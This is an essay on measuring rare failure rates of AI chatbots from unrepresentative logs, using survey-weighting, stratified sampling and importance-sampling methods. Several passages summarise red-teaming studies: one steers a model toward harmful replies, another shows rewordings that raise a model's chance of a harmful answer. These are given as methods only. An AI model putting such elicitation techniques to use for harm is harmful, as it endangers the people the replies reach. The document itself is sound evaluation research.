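This could happen if, among newcomers, the model failed only people with a chronic illness, at 500 per 100,000. If they sent 20% of newcomers' messages in the log, the rate for newcomers would be 100. If the company then advertised its next release to patients and their share rose to 60%, the rate would rise to 300. Account age would be the right variable to weight on, but weighting on it alone would miss this increase. A company that recorded chronic illness could weight newcomers with and without one separately and get the right rate.

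Doubly robust estimation would also give 22 in this case. It needs only one of its two models to be correct, but both are fitted to the newcomers in the log. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, tested the method on simulated surveys. When one of the two models was correct and there was no hidden difference, the bias stayed below 0.03. When people's willingness to respond depended on the missing answer itself, the bias was about 0.23, and at most 0.2% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value.

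The weighted rate of 22 is still closer to 42 than the raw rate of 13.6 is. But weighting can make an estimate worse. If future newcomers were easy to serve, with 5 failures per 100,000, the true rate would be 12.5 and the raw rate would be a much better forecast. The two forecasts are equally accurate at a newcomer rate of 58 per 100,000, and the weighted one is better above that.

A developer can't test for hidden differences using the log, because the test would need outcomes from the cases the log leaves out. Bradley adds that a correlation of 0.005 between responding and the outcome can be disastrous, so the test would also have to be extremely sensitive. *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data* (2025) describes a check in which researchers who have the outcome in both a random sample and a self-selected one compare the two estimates before deciding whether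 to combine them. To use this check, a developer would first need graded replies from a random sample of the target population.

### Which variables a developer has

Weighting by a variable helps if the variable is related both to being in the log and to the model's failures. Bradley describes how pollsters learned this in the 2016 US presidential election. White Americans without college degrees were less likely to answer polls and more likely to support Donald Trump. Many pollsters did not weight by education, because it had mattered less in earlier elections.

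The important variable can also change during a campaign. In 2020, people who had already voted were more likely to answer polls and more likely to be committed supporters of Joe Biden, even compared with other Democrats. The *New York Times* and its polling partner noticed in time and began to weight by whether someone had voted early. A *Washington Post* poll in late October put Biden 17 points ahead in Wisconsin, which he won by 0.6 points.

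AI developers normally know each account's country, language, age and plan, and how often its owner uses the product. A classifier can identify the topic of each conversation. Developers usually don't know a user's income, debts, health, education or living situation, which often determine whether a reply is dangerous. Country and plan are weak substitutes for income. Topic is a weak substitute for health, because a person with a history of anorexia may ask only how to lose weight.

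Even the variables a developer has may not reach the evaluators. Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers before replaying conversations, so anyone who followed their procedure would have to attach country, plan and account age before removing the identifiers. Together, these details could identify someone in a small country, so the developer would need to use broad bands, such as "joined within the past year". Broader bands can hide more differences among the customers within them.

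Reweighting on a set of variables may work for one kind of failure but not for another, as Bradley points out about survey questions. Topic is probably important for calculator hacking, which depends on the task. Emotional reliance may depend more on how long and how often someone has used the chatbot. A developer who publishes 20 failure rates with one set of weights assumes that the same variables are enough for all 20.

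### Target shares for people who have not arrived

To correct for gaps in the current log, a developer can count the messages each group sends, because the product also handles messages from opted-out users. Tigre and Souto require similar information before they allow a correction: a complete list of the people invited and a record of who responded, but no such list exists for next year's users.

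A developer could estimate future shares by extending recent trends. This should work for slow changes, such as the falling share of ChatGPT messages from people aged 18 to 24. It will work badly for newcomers, whose share can jump after a launch. Records of previous launches and the developer's plans to enter a country or cut a price would be better guides to newcomers. If the developer releases the model to a small share of customers first, it can replace its guesses with real counts within days, although customers who volunteer for early access would be self-selected.

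Survey researchers face a milder form of this problem. Bradley notes that census figures may be years out of date and that researchers rarely quantify the uncertainty in their target shares. In the example, each percentage point of replies that moves from established users to newcomers adds 0.9 per 100,000 to the weighted rate. If newcomers receive 5% of replies instead of 10%, with established users making up the difference, the rate will be 17.5. If they receive 20%, it will be 31. A developer who publishes only the central figure of 22 omits this range, which comes from uncertainty in the launch forecast, not from the model.

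### Weighting people or weighting prompts

A developer could also weight prompts by their content instead of their author, for example by sorting them into topics and matching the topics' target shares. Apart from account settings such as memory or protections for teenagers, a model's reply depends only on the text it receives. If two people send the same conversation, one in the log and one outside it, the model is equally likely to write an undesired reply to each. Weighting on the full text would therefore leave no hidden differences, as long as the grader also judges only the text.

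But almost no two long conversations are identical, so matching on the full text would leave almost no overlap. The developer has to use broader categories, which again hide differences between conversations. "Health", for example, covers both a question about vitamins and a question about stopping an antipsychotic drug.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) shows that prompts with the same content can get different results when written in different styles. Language models rewrote test questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people, such as a teenager or a native Spanish speaker, without changing the information in them. Most of the styles lowered the scores of the ten models tested, compared with a standard rewrite. The styles were artificial and the tests measured accuracy rather than safety, but the result suggests that weighting by topic alone would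 miss some of the effect of who is writing.

The other difficulty is finding target shares. A developer can count opted-out customers in Brazil without reading their conversations, but to learn what those customers ask about, someone or something has to process the text. Customers who opted out might reasonably object to this, even if an automated classifier did it and kept only the totals. So the variables closest to the cause of failures are the hardest to count outside the log, and a developer may have target shares only for variables that reveal little about what people type.

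Reweighting by account variables, topic and language together is probably best for ordinary failures. Account variables can correct for known gaps in the customer base, while topic and language can correct for differences in what the logged members of each group ask. None of these helps when the danger depends on a circumstance that doesn't appear in the text.

### How much bias weighting has removed

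The most direct evidence comes from a study by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) used over 30,000 interviews with volunteers from three companies' online panels, and compared their answers to 24 questions with the results of high-quality federal surveys. Without weights, the answers were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The best of many weighting procedures reduced this bias by about 30%, to about 6 points.

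The choice of variables mattered far more than the choice of method. Adding political variables, such as party and voter registration, to the usual demographic ones cut the average error by a further 1.4 points, while no complicated method beat simple raking by more than 0.3 points. The political variables helped most with questions about political engagement, where the unweighted error was 22.3 points. Demographic weights alone removed 2.9 points of that error, and adding political variables increased the reduction to 11.7 points. On personal finance, the political variables made the estimates slightly worse. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people made almost no difference.

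Reweighting worked much better for the Xbox poll of the 2012 US presidential election. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people, conducted on Microsoft's games console. Men made up 93% of respondents, compared with 47% of voters, and 65% of respondents were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19% of voters. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

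Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, and applied MRP. The cell sizes came from the 2008 exit polls, so the target shares were four years old. On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to use a games console, the estimate was within one percentage point of the 2012 exit poll.

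Weighting worked much better here than for Pew, most likely because party, ideology and past vote predict a person's next vote extremely well, so hidden differences could have little effect. The poll was also large enough to include thousands of women, which kept overlap mostly intact. However, this is one election, and the researchers published their adjusted forecasts after the result was known. For most AI failures, nobody has found a variable as predictive as past vote. The closest equivalent may be whether an earlier model failed on the same prompt or with the same user.

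Weights may also help explain changes over time within a single log. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox poll for party affiliation and found that much of the apparent movement in support came from changes in which party's supporters were answering. Williams and colleagues found large weekly swings in failure rates for a single model. Weighting every week to the same mix of users and topics would show how much of those swings came from changes in the mix.

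Pew's figure of 30% is not a forecast for chat logs. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that people in opt-in surveys also give inaccurate answers, which weighting doesn't correct, so Pew's weights may have removed more than 30% of the error that came from selection. A log records what people actually typed, but a grader can misjudge the replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a standard formula:

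true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier example of a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2 in every 10,000 acceptable replies, the measured rate was 29 per 100,000, and the formula recovers the true rate of 10. But if the company wrongly put the false-alarm rate at 2.5 in 10,000, it would calculate about 4. Correcting a low failure rate for grading mistakes therefore requires a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. After weighting, that estimate also has to hold for the groups with the largest weights.

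Weighting also can't repair a poor simulation, which caused most of the largest errors in Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4.

### Doubly robust estimates with model judges

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied these methods to ratings of AI replies. Their study deals with changes in the mix of raters, not of the chatbot's users. They use ratings from one set of people and conversations to estimate the average rating for a different set. To help predict the human ratings, they add ratings from a language model that plays a rater with a given age, sex or background.

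One experiment used 1,000 conversations from PRISM. The available ratings covered conversations on controversial subjects, while the target was conversations in which people chose their own subject. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings so that the researchers could know the true average. The other experiment used 300 conversations from DICES, which people had rated for harmfulness. In both, the researchers controlled how much the rated and target conversations differed and how many ratings were missing. The table averages the results over all these conditions.

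| Method | PRISM: error on a 1–100 scale | PRISM: 95% intervals containing the truth | DICES: error on a 1–4 scale | DICES: 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Inverse-propensity weights | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights from one model | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

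Weighting alone gave worse estimates than no correction in both experiments. Guerdan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating weights from text, where small propensities produce very large, unstable weights. Their formula also doesn't rescale the weights to average 1. If the estimated weights average 0.7, every result comes out 30% too low, which may explain part of the 25-point error. Chen and colleagues found that rescaling the weights reduced the error in all their simulations with a correct weighting model.

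The best doubly robust version, which learned the weights directly instead of dividing one model's output by another's, reduced the error by about two-thirds on PRISM and four-fifths on DICES. Its 95% intervals still missed the true value in 14% of the DICES trials. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would give the same conversation the same ratings in both settings, and the experiments were designed to meet this assumption. They show that a doubly robust estimate can handle a large shift in recorded characteristics, including conversation content, and that developers should not rely on weights alone when they estimate those weights from text.

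### How wrong the weighted rate could still be

No method can rule out hidden differences, but a developer can calculate how large they would have to be to change a decision. In the three-group example, the true rate is 12 failures per 100,000 plus a tenth of the newcomers' rate. If the company would delay a launch at 30 failures per 100,000, the newcomers' rate would have to reach 180, or 1.8 times the rate in the log, to cause a delay. People who know the product can then discuss whether a factor of 1.8 is plausible, as it clearly is for newcomers from a new country or a new advertising campaign.

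A developer can use the variables it already has to get a sense of how much an unrecorded one might matter. Weighting by account age raised the estimate from 13.6 to 22, a factor of 1.6. If accounting for some unrecorded characteristic would raise it again by the same factor, the true rate would be about 36. The developer could repeat this for language, plan and topic by leaving each out of the weighting in turn and checking how much the estimate changes.

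Survey researchers have a more formal version, called a "robustness value." *Sensitivity analysis for survey weights*, a guide to a software package, calculates one for an example poll and gets 0.05. This means the poll's estimate would cross 50% if the error from an omitted variable explained 5% of the variation in the ideal weights and 5% of the variation in people's answers.

A robustness value needs careful reading when failures are rare. The same calculation gives a robustness value of about 0.025 for a hidden difference that would move the weighted rate from 22 to 42. Explaining even 2.5% of the variation in failures is almost impossible, because whether any single reply fails is mostly chance. The three account-age groups explain only about 0.01% of it, even though their failure rates differ tenfold. A developer might conclude that the estimate of 22 is very secure.

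Yet the patients in the earlier example cause this error. Leaving out chronic illness accounts for about 53% of the variation in the ideal weights but only 0.06% of the variation in failures. The robustness value covers only the case where the two percentages are equal, so it misses a characteristic that barely predicts any single failure but strongly affects who is in the log. For rare failures, a developer would do better to vary the two percentages separately, or to ask how much worse the missing people would have to fare to change the conclusion.

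## Sampling by group and adding people the logs lack

Reweighting happens after grading, so it can't change how many replies were graded from each group. In the three-group example, newcomers received only about 4,000 of the 200,000 graded replies, and the four failures among them accounted for almost half of the weighted rate. A developer can avoid this by deciding how many replies to draw from each group before grading any. People who aren't in the log can't be sampled this way, so the developer has to find them elsewhere.

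### Choosing how many replies to grade in each group

In stratified sampling, the developer divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The developer then averages the groups' failure rates, weighting each by the group's target share, as in post-stratification.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the division that gives the most precise overall rate for a fixed number of graded replies:

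group's share of the sample = (*Nⱼ* × *Sⱼ*) / Σ (*Nⱼ* × *Sⱼ*)

Here *Nⱼ* is the group's size in the target population and *Sⱼ* is the standard deviation of its outcomes. Large groups get more of the sample because they count for more in the average, and groups with varied outcomes get more because their rates are harder to estimate. For a rare failure, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the failure rate, so a group that fails ten times as often has a standard deviation about 3.2 times as large.

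| Group | Share of target | Failures per 100,000 | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established users | 60% | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0060 | 45% |
| Recent users | 30% | 20 | 0.0141 | 0.0042 | 32% |
| Newcomers | 10% | 100 | 0.0316 | 0.0032 | 24% |

Newcomers make up 24% of the sample, more than twice their share of the target and twelve times their share of the log. The next table compares four ways to divide 200,000 graded replies, with approximate 95% margins of error per 100,000 replies.

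| Division of the sample | Replies to newcomers | Margin for the overall rate of 22 | Margin for the newcomers' rate of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the log | 4,000 | 11.1 | 98 |
| Same shares as the target | 20,000 | 6.5 | 44 |
| Equal shares | 67,000 | 6.1 | 24 |
| Neyman allocation | 47,000 | 5.9 | 29 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer sampling groups in proportion to their share of the log. With Neyman allocation, about 56,000 graded replies would be as informative as 200,000 drawn at random from the log. But grading the same number of replies from each group works nearly as well, and it doesn't require the developer to guess any failure rates.

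This is an advantage because nobody knows the standard deviations before grading. A developer could estimate them from a small pilot, but a pilot of 1,000 replies to newcomers has a 37% chance of containing no failures. If it did, the estimated standard deviation would be zero and, under the formula, the developer would grade no more replies to newcomers.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) reduces this risk by choosing one reply at a time. Its method draws a plausible standard deviation for each group, given the results so far, and samples next from the group where one more label should help most. A group with little data has a wide range of plausible values, so the method keeps sampling from it. In a test on online comments, its squared error was about 7% to 14% lower than with equal shares. When the pilot was small, simpler rules that relied on it could do more than ten times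 worse than the ideal division.

Poor guesses of the standard deviations can also come from a model's predictions. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) used predicted accuracy to set them. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling until the researchers calibrated the predictions to match observed accuracy. Even after calibration, Neyman allocation beat proportional shares on only one dataset.

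Morikawa and colleagues' version of the formula also accounts for cost by dividing each group's standard deviation by the square root of the price of a label. If newcomers' replies needed a translator and cost four times as much to grade, their share of the sample would fall from 24% to 13%.

Neyman allocation is designed to estimate the overall failure rate precisely, so a developer who mainly wants to know how the worst-off group fares should sample that group more heavily than the method prescribes. Still, it can draw far more replies from a small group than proportional sampling would. Suppose messages with signs of suicidal thoughts make up 0.05% of traffic, and the model fails on 5% of them but on only 1 in 100,000 of the rest. In a sample of 200,000 replies, Neyman allocation would draw about 6,700 from this group, while proportional sampling would draw 100.

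To sample by group, the developer first needs a classifier to sort the whole log. The classifier's mistakes don't bias the overall rate, because a crisis message it misses stays in the other group and can still enter the sample. But the rate for the small group describes the messages the classifier flagged, which may differ from the messages of people in crisis.

### Undoing the oversampling

The raw failure rate in the Neyman sample would be about 34 per 100,000, because the sample contains too many newcomers. Weighting the groups by their target shares brings it back to 22. More generally, inverse-propensity weighting undoes the oversampling, and here the developer knows each reply's chance of selection exactly:

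failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* / *πᵢ*)

*N* is the number of replies in the log, *yᵢ* is 1 if sampled reply *i* is a failure and 0 if not, and *πᵢ* is the probability that the developer would select that reply.

Suppose a classifier marks 100,000 of the 10 million replies in a log as risky. The developer grades one in ten of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, about 20,000 replies in all, and finds 20 failures among the risky replies and one among the others. Each of the 20 represents ten failures in the log and the other one represents 1,000, so the estimated total is 1,200 failures, or 12 per 100,000 replies.

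The estimate is unbiased but depends heavily on that single failure. Without it, the estimate would have been 2 per 100,000, and one more like it would have raised the estimate to 22. Oversampling works well only if the classifier finds most of the failures, leaving few in the lightly sampled part.

Pinterest has used this approach every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content*. The company is more likely to select items with more views or higher risk scores from a moderation model. The score only guides the sampling, and a language model then labels each selected item.

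Pinterest gives every item a chance of being sampled by adding a small constant to each score and assigning unscored items the day's median score. If the risk model gets worse, the margin of error usually widens, with little or no bias. Giving the score too much influence also widens the margin, because the weights become very uneven. Dobi and colleagues therefore advise giving the score only as much influence as the developer needs to find enough violations.

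One daily sample can be broken down by country, part of the site or age of the content. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is further evidence that complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample.

Pinterest samples from a record of everything people viewed that day, but an AI developer's log lacks whole categories of conversation, so the overlap problem remains.

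### Failures that are rare for each prompt

Oversampling risky prompts helps when a few kinds of prompt cause most failures. But a model can answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then fail, because its output is partly random.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

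To avoid drawing so many, they applied the logic of oversampling to replies, a technique called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each reply by

(probability under the real model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. If each harmful reply has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Among 500 replies from the real model, probably none would be harmful. In the experiments, importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

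Importance sampling has its own form of undercoverage. If the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful reply that the real model does produce, the sample will contain few of those replies, and each will have a very large weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can then collapse even though the sample contains many failures. Angell and colleagues reduce the risk by mixing the real model's word choices into the unsafe version's.

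*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that samples only from the real model. It repeatedly shifts sampling towards half-written replies that seem likely to fail, based on the model's internal activity.

A developer could combine these methods with stratified sampling by drawing prompts from each group and estimating each prompt's failure probability. Nobody appears to have shown that this works on ordinary traffic. Angell and colleagues used small sets of prompts chosen because they had a real chance of causing failures, and suggest natural prompts as future work.

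In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the related problem of predicting how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its developer tested. They estimate each test prompt's failure probability *p* and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

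The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study cases where this assumption fails. Small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about 1 in a million to 19%. A forecast based on current customers' prompts could therefore be far off for newcomers who phrase the same request differently.

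### Estimating rates for many small groups

Even a well-designed sample leaves few labels per group when there are dozens of groups. Survey statisticians call estimating from so little data per group small area estimation, after the small districts for which governments need figures. Kawano and colleagues, who simulated a biased log using the PRISM ratings, apply this method to AI evaluation in two steps.

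The first step corrects a model judge's scores with human ratings from a random sample, much as doubly robust estimation corrects a model's predictions. If the judge's average for a group is 70 and people rate the sampled responses 6 points higher on average than the judge, the corrected average is 76. A weak judge can add more noise than it removes, so Kawano and colleagues estimate from the data how much weight to give its scores.

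The second step, called smoothing, pulls each group's estimate towards a pattern shared by all the groups, such as a line relating human ratings to the judge's average scores:

smoothed estimate = *w* × (group's own estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (value predicted by the pattern)

The weight *w* is σ² / (σ² + *d*), where σ² measures how much groups really differ from the pattern and *d* is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate. More labels make *d* smaller, which moves the group's final estimate away from the pattern and toward its own data.

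The researchers tested the method on two datasets in which they knew every outcome. One was a benchmark of 9,324 questions in 34 task types, on which they estimated Phi-4's accuracy. They used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly instead of a judge. The other was PRISM, which they treated as traffic from a deployed service and divided into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. Here they used a judge and features of the conversation, such as response length. In both tests, they used a tenth of the outcomes as labels.

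| Method | Benchmark: typical error, percentage points | PRISM: typical error on a 1–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Corrected | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Corrected and smoothed | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Corrected and smoothed, with related groups sharing more | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Smoothing helped more than correction on PRISM. The judge's predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with group averages, so the judge was most useful for describing the shared pattern. In the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, the average width of the 95% intervals fell from 15 points to 7.

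Both tests drew labels at random within each group, so they don't show that the method can repair a biased log.

Smoothing can also hide a group that is truly unusual. Suppose the pattern predicts 20 failures per 100,000 for speakers of a certain language, and groups usually differ from the pattern by about 10. Suppose also that the true rate for these speakers is 100 per 100,000, and the sample shows exactly that rate.

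| Graded replies to the group | Weight on its own result | Smoothed rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4% | 23 |
| 40,000 | 29% | 43 |
| 400,000 | 80% | 84 |

With 4,000 replies, the smoothed rate looks normal, but its 95% interval of about 4 to 42 excludes the true rate. Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that the method's assumptions matter most in the smallest groups. Their good overall results don't rule out this problem, because those results are averages over all the groups and, for PRISM, give large groups more weight. A developer should publish the unsmoothed rate next to the smoothed one and grade more replies wherever the two differ greatly.

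### Finding people outside the log

Smoothing can produce an estimate for a group with no labels by relying entirely on the pattern across the other groups. Kawano and colleagues say it is still an open question when such estimates are reliable. The alternative is to collect data from the missing people and treat them as one more group, with their own failure rate and target share. The best source for that data depends on who or what is missing.

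| Gap in the log | Most useful source | Who is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who opted out | A random sample of all accounts, with consent | People who decline |
| Long conversations and uploaded files | Donated chat histories | People who would not share a history |
| Users' health, debts or other circumstances | A recruited panel | People who do not join panels |
| Customers in a new country | A staged release | People who join later |
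| Situations nobody has tested | Simulated users | Real people with unusual combinations of traits |

A newspaper that polls voters from a telephone directory that omits some of them can also sample from a second frame, the electoral register. Similarly, a developer could use its list of accounts to invite a random sample of opted-out customers to share some conversations for a single study. Suppose again that these customers receive 10% of replies and the log shows 10 failures per 100,000 replies. If the developer grades 20,000 replies to those who accept and finds eight failures, their rate is 40 per 100,000 and the combined rate is 13 per 100,000.

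The second rate is based on only eight failures, so it is very uncertain, at 17 to 79 per 100,000. But it has a weight of only one tenth in the combined rate, which is therefore between about 11 and 17 per 100,000, ignoring sampling error in the log. A fairly small sample of the missing people can thus improve the estimate more than millions of extra logged conversations.

The weakness of this method is that customers can refuse. If those who accept receive a third of the missing replies, nearly 7% of all replies remain unmeasured, and people with the most to hide are probably the least likely to accept. Sampling from a list of home addresses would also reach people who are not yet customers. People already in the log could then be sampled from either the log or the address list, so the developer would have to ask about their use and avoid counting them twice.

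PRISM's ratings came from a recruited panel of 1,500 people. Researchers can ask panel members about their health, education or debts, and recruit more people from any group that is too small. However, participants write because someone asked them to, and a person paid to discuss money may write a very different message from someone who can't pay the rent. Panels that anyone can join also have the self-selection errors that Pew measured.

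Participants might also use a chatbot to write their answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true share may be higher, since three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services. If it is close to 1%, AI-written answers are a smaller worry than who joins the panel.

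People who donate their chat histories, unlike panel members, hand over conversations they wrote for their own purposes. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for a ChatGPT history and another $3 for optional files, which included uploaded documents and images. Donations can therefore supply attachments that a test set lacks because it excludes them.

The main question is who donates. Sehgal and colleagues' participants had passed through several stages of selection:

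- 4,600 people answered the eligibility questions for an earlier study.
- 2,884 qualified, by using ChatGPT at least weekly and having had an account for at least a month.
- 767 completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history, 27% of those who qualified.
- 425 later agreed to share their Prolific records as well.

The 425 people who shared a second time were much like the 342 who didn't. Both groups had about one ChatGPT conversation every four days, and demographic differences were small. But everyone in this comparison had already donated a chat history, so it doesn't show how donors differ from the 2,117 people who qualified for the first study and did not donate. That difference matters more for a test set.

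Donors seem to include few older people. Of the 408 workers, 7.6% were 55 or over, compared with 17.4% in a broader survey of Prolific workers. Four of Karnam and colleagues' 300 donors were 65 or over. The weekly-use rule also excludes occasional users. In a follow-up to the broader survey, more than a third of respondents used ChatGPT less than once a week.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a looser entry rule in their four-country study. They required only active use, and a quarter of their donors had 15 conversations or fewer. They also removed names and contact details on the donor's computer before the upload, which may reassure some people. But all these studies recruited through websites that pay for small online tasks, so combining them would not add people who never use such sites.

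In a staged release, a developer entering a new country can give the model to a small random share of customers there, grade the replies, and expand only if the failure rate is acceptable. This provides real requests from new users to the new model, which no other source does. If the developer grades 10,000 replies, a failure rate of 100 per 100,000 would produce about 10 failures and a rate of 300 per 100,000 would produce about 30, which is enough to tell the two rates apart fairly reliably.

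A staged release exposes real people to the model's failures. This may be acceptable for calculator hacking, but not for replies that could encourage suicide. A staged release is therefore a poor way to first test a model with children or people in crisis. Jones and colleagues add that a trial release can't account for later changes in what people ask.

A language model can simulate users such as a pensioner in debt or a teenager with an eating disorder, at almost no cost and with no risk to anyone. Researchers usually check simulated users one question at a time, comparing the spread of their answers with real survey results. A simulated population could pass this check with the right shares of pensioners and people in debt, yet include no pensioners in debt.

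Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated people's whole sets of answers. Six models answered 100 questions from each of two US surveys while playing people with given traits, such as sex, age and education. The researchers measured the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one, then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the equivalent distance between real people. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people cover the population as well as another human sample would.

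| Source of simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Answers drawn to preserve correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The models did worse than a crude method that draws each of a person's answers independently at random. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because both statistical methods used the real survey answers. But even with their answers corrected to match the real distributions, the models did worse than the other statistical method, which preserves correlations between answers.

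The models failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B produced people close to typical respondents and missed unusual ones. On the election survey, other models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

Generating more simulated people improved results only slowly. Even with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that scale had ratios of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey. Larger models, including GPT-5.4, generally did a little better, but still did worse than the method that preserves correlations. Models released since then may do even better.

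These were survey answers, and nobody has shown that simulated chat messages fail in the same way. But the simulations tended to miss the unusual people a safety evaluator most needs. Evaluators can use simulated users to discover that a failure is possible, but not to estimate how often it happens, because nobody knows how many real people each one represents.

### What a report should state

To judge a failure rate, a reader needs to know whose conversations produced it. The table gives an example with invented figures for the three-group company.

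| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Replies to all customers of the consumer chatbot in the three months after launch |
| Frame | Logged replies to customers who share their data |
| Exclusions | Opted-out accounts and temporary chats, 10% of all replies; no data on their failure rate |
| Unit | Failures per 100,000 replies |
| Dates | Prompts from 1 September to 30 November 2026 |
| Weights | Account age, to expected shares of 60%, 30% and 10% |
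| Group sample sizes | 89,500 established, 63,300 recent, 47,200 newcomers, with 9, 13 and 47 failures |
| Result | 22 per 100,000, with a 95% margin of about 6 from sampling alone |

The report should list the population and the frame separately, because the difference between them is the coverage error. It should also state what share of replies each exclusion removes, so that readers can use the undercoverage formula with their own guess of the failure rate among the missing replies. Finally, it should give the result under other plausible weights, because in this example uncertainty about the launch matters more than sampling error.

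Dobi and colleagues similarly define their measure as the share of one day's views that went to content breaking the policy in force that day. They also recommend checking the grader on a random subsample drawn with the same selection probabilities, since test cases chosen for convenience may give inaccurate estimates of the grader's error rates. A developer should publish those error rates and the grader's version along with the result.

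Roy Chowdhury and Garimella are unusually direct about whom their study leaves out. They say that their results describe active, digitally literate ChatGPT users they could reach through one paid-task website, and that the study doesn't include people who use AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine.

Group sample sizes matter most when a report shows no failures, because zero failures in 47,200 replies is much stronger evidence of a low failure rate than zero in 400. A table that shows only "0.0%" for both hides this difference.
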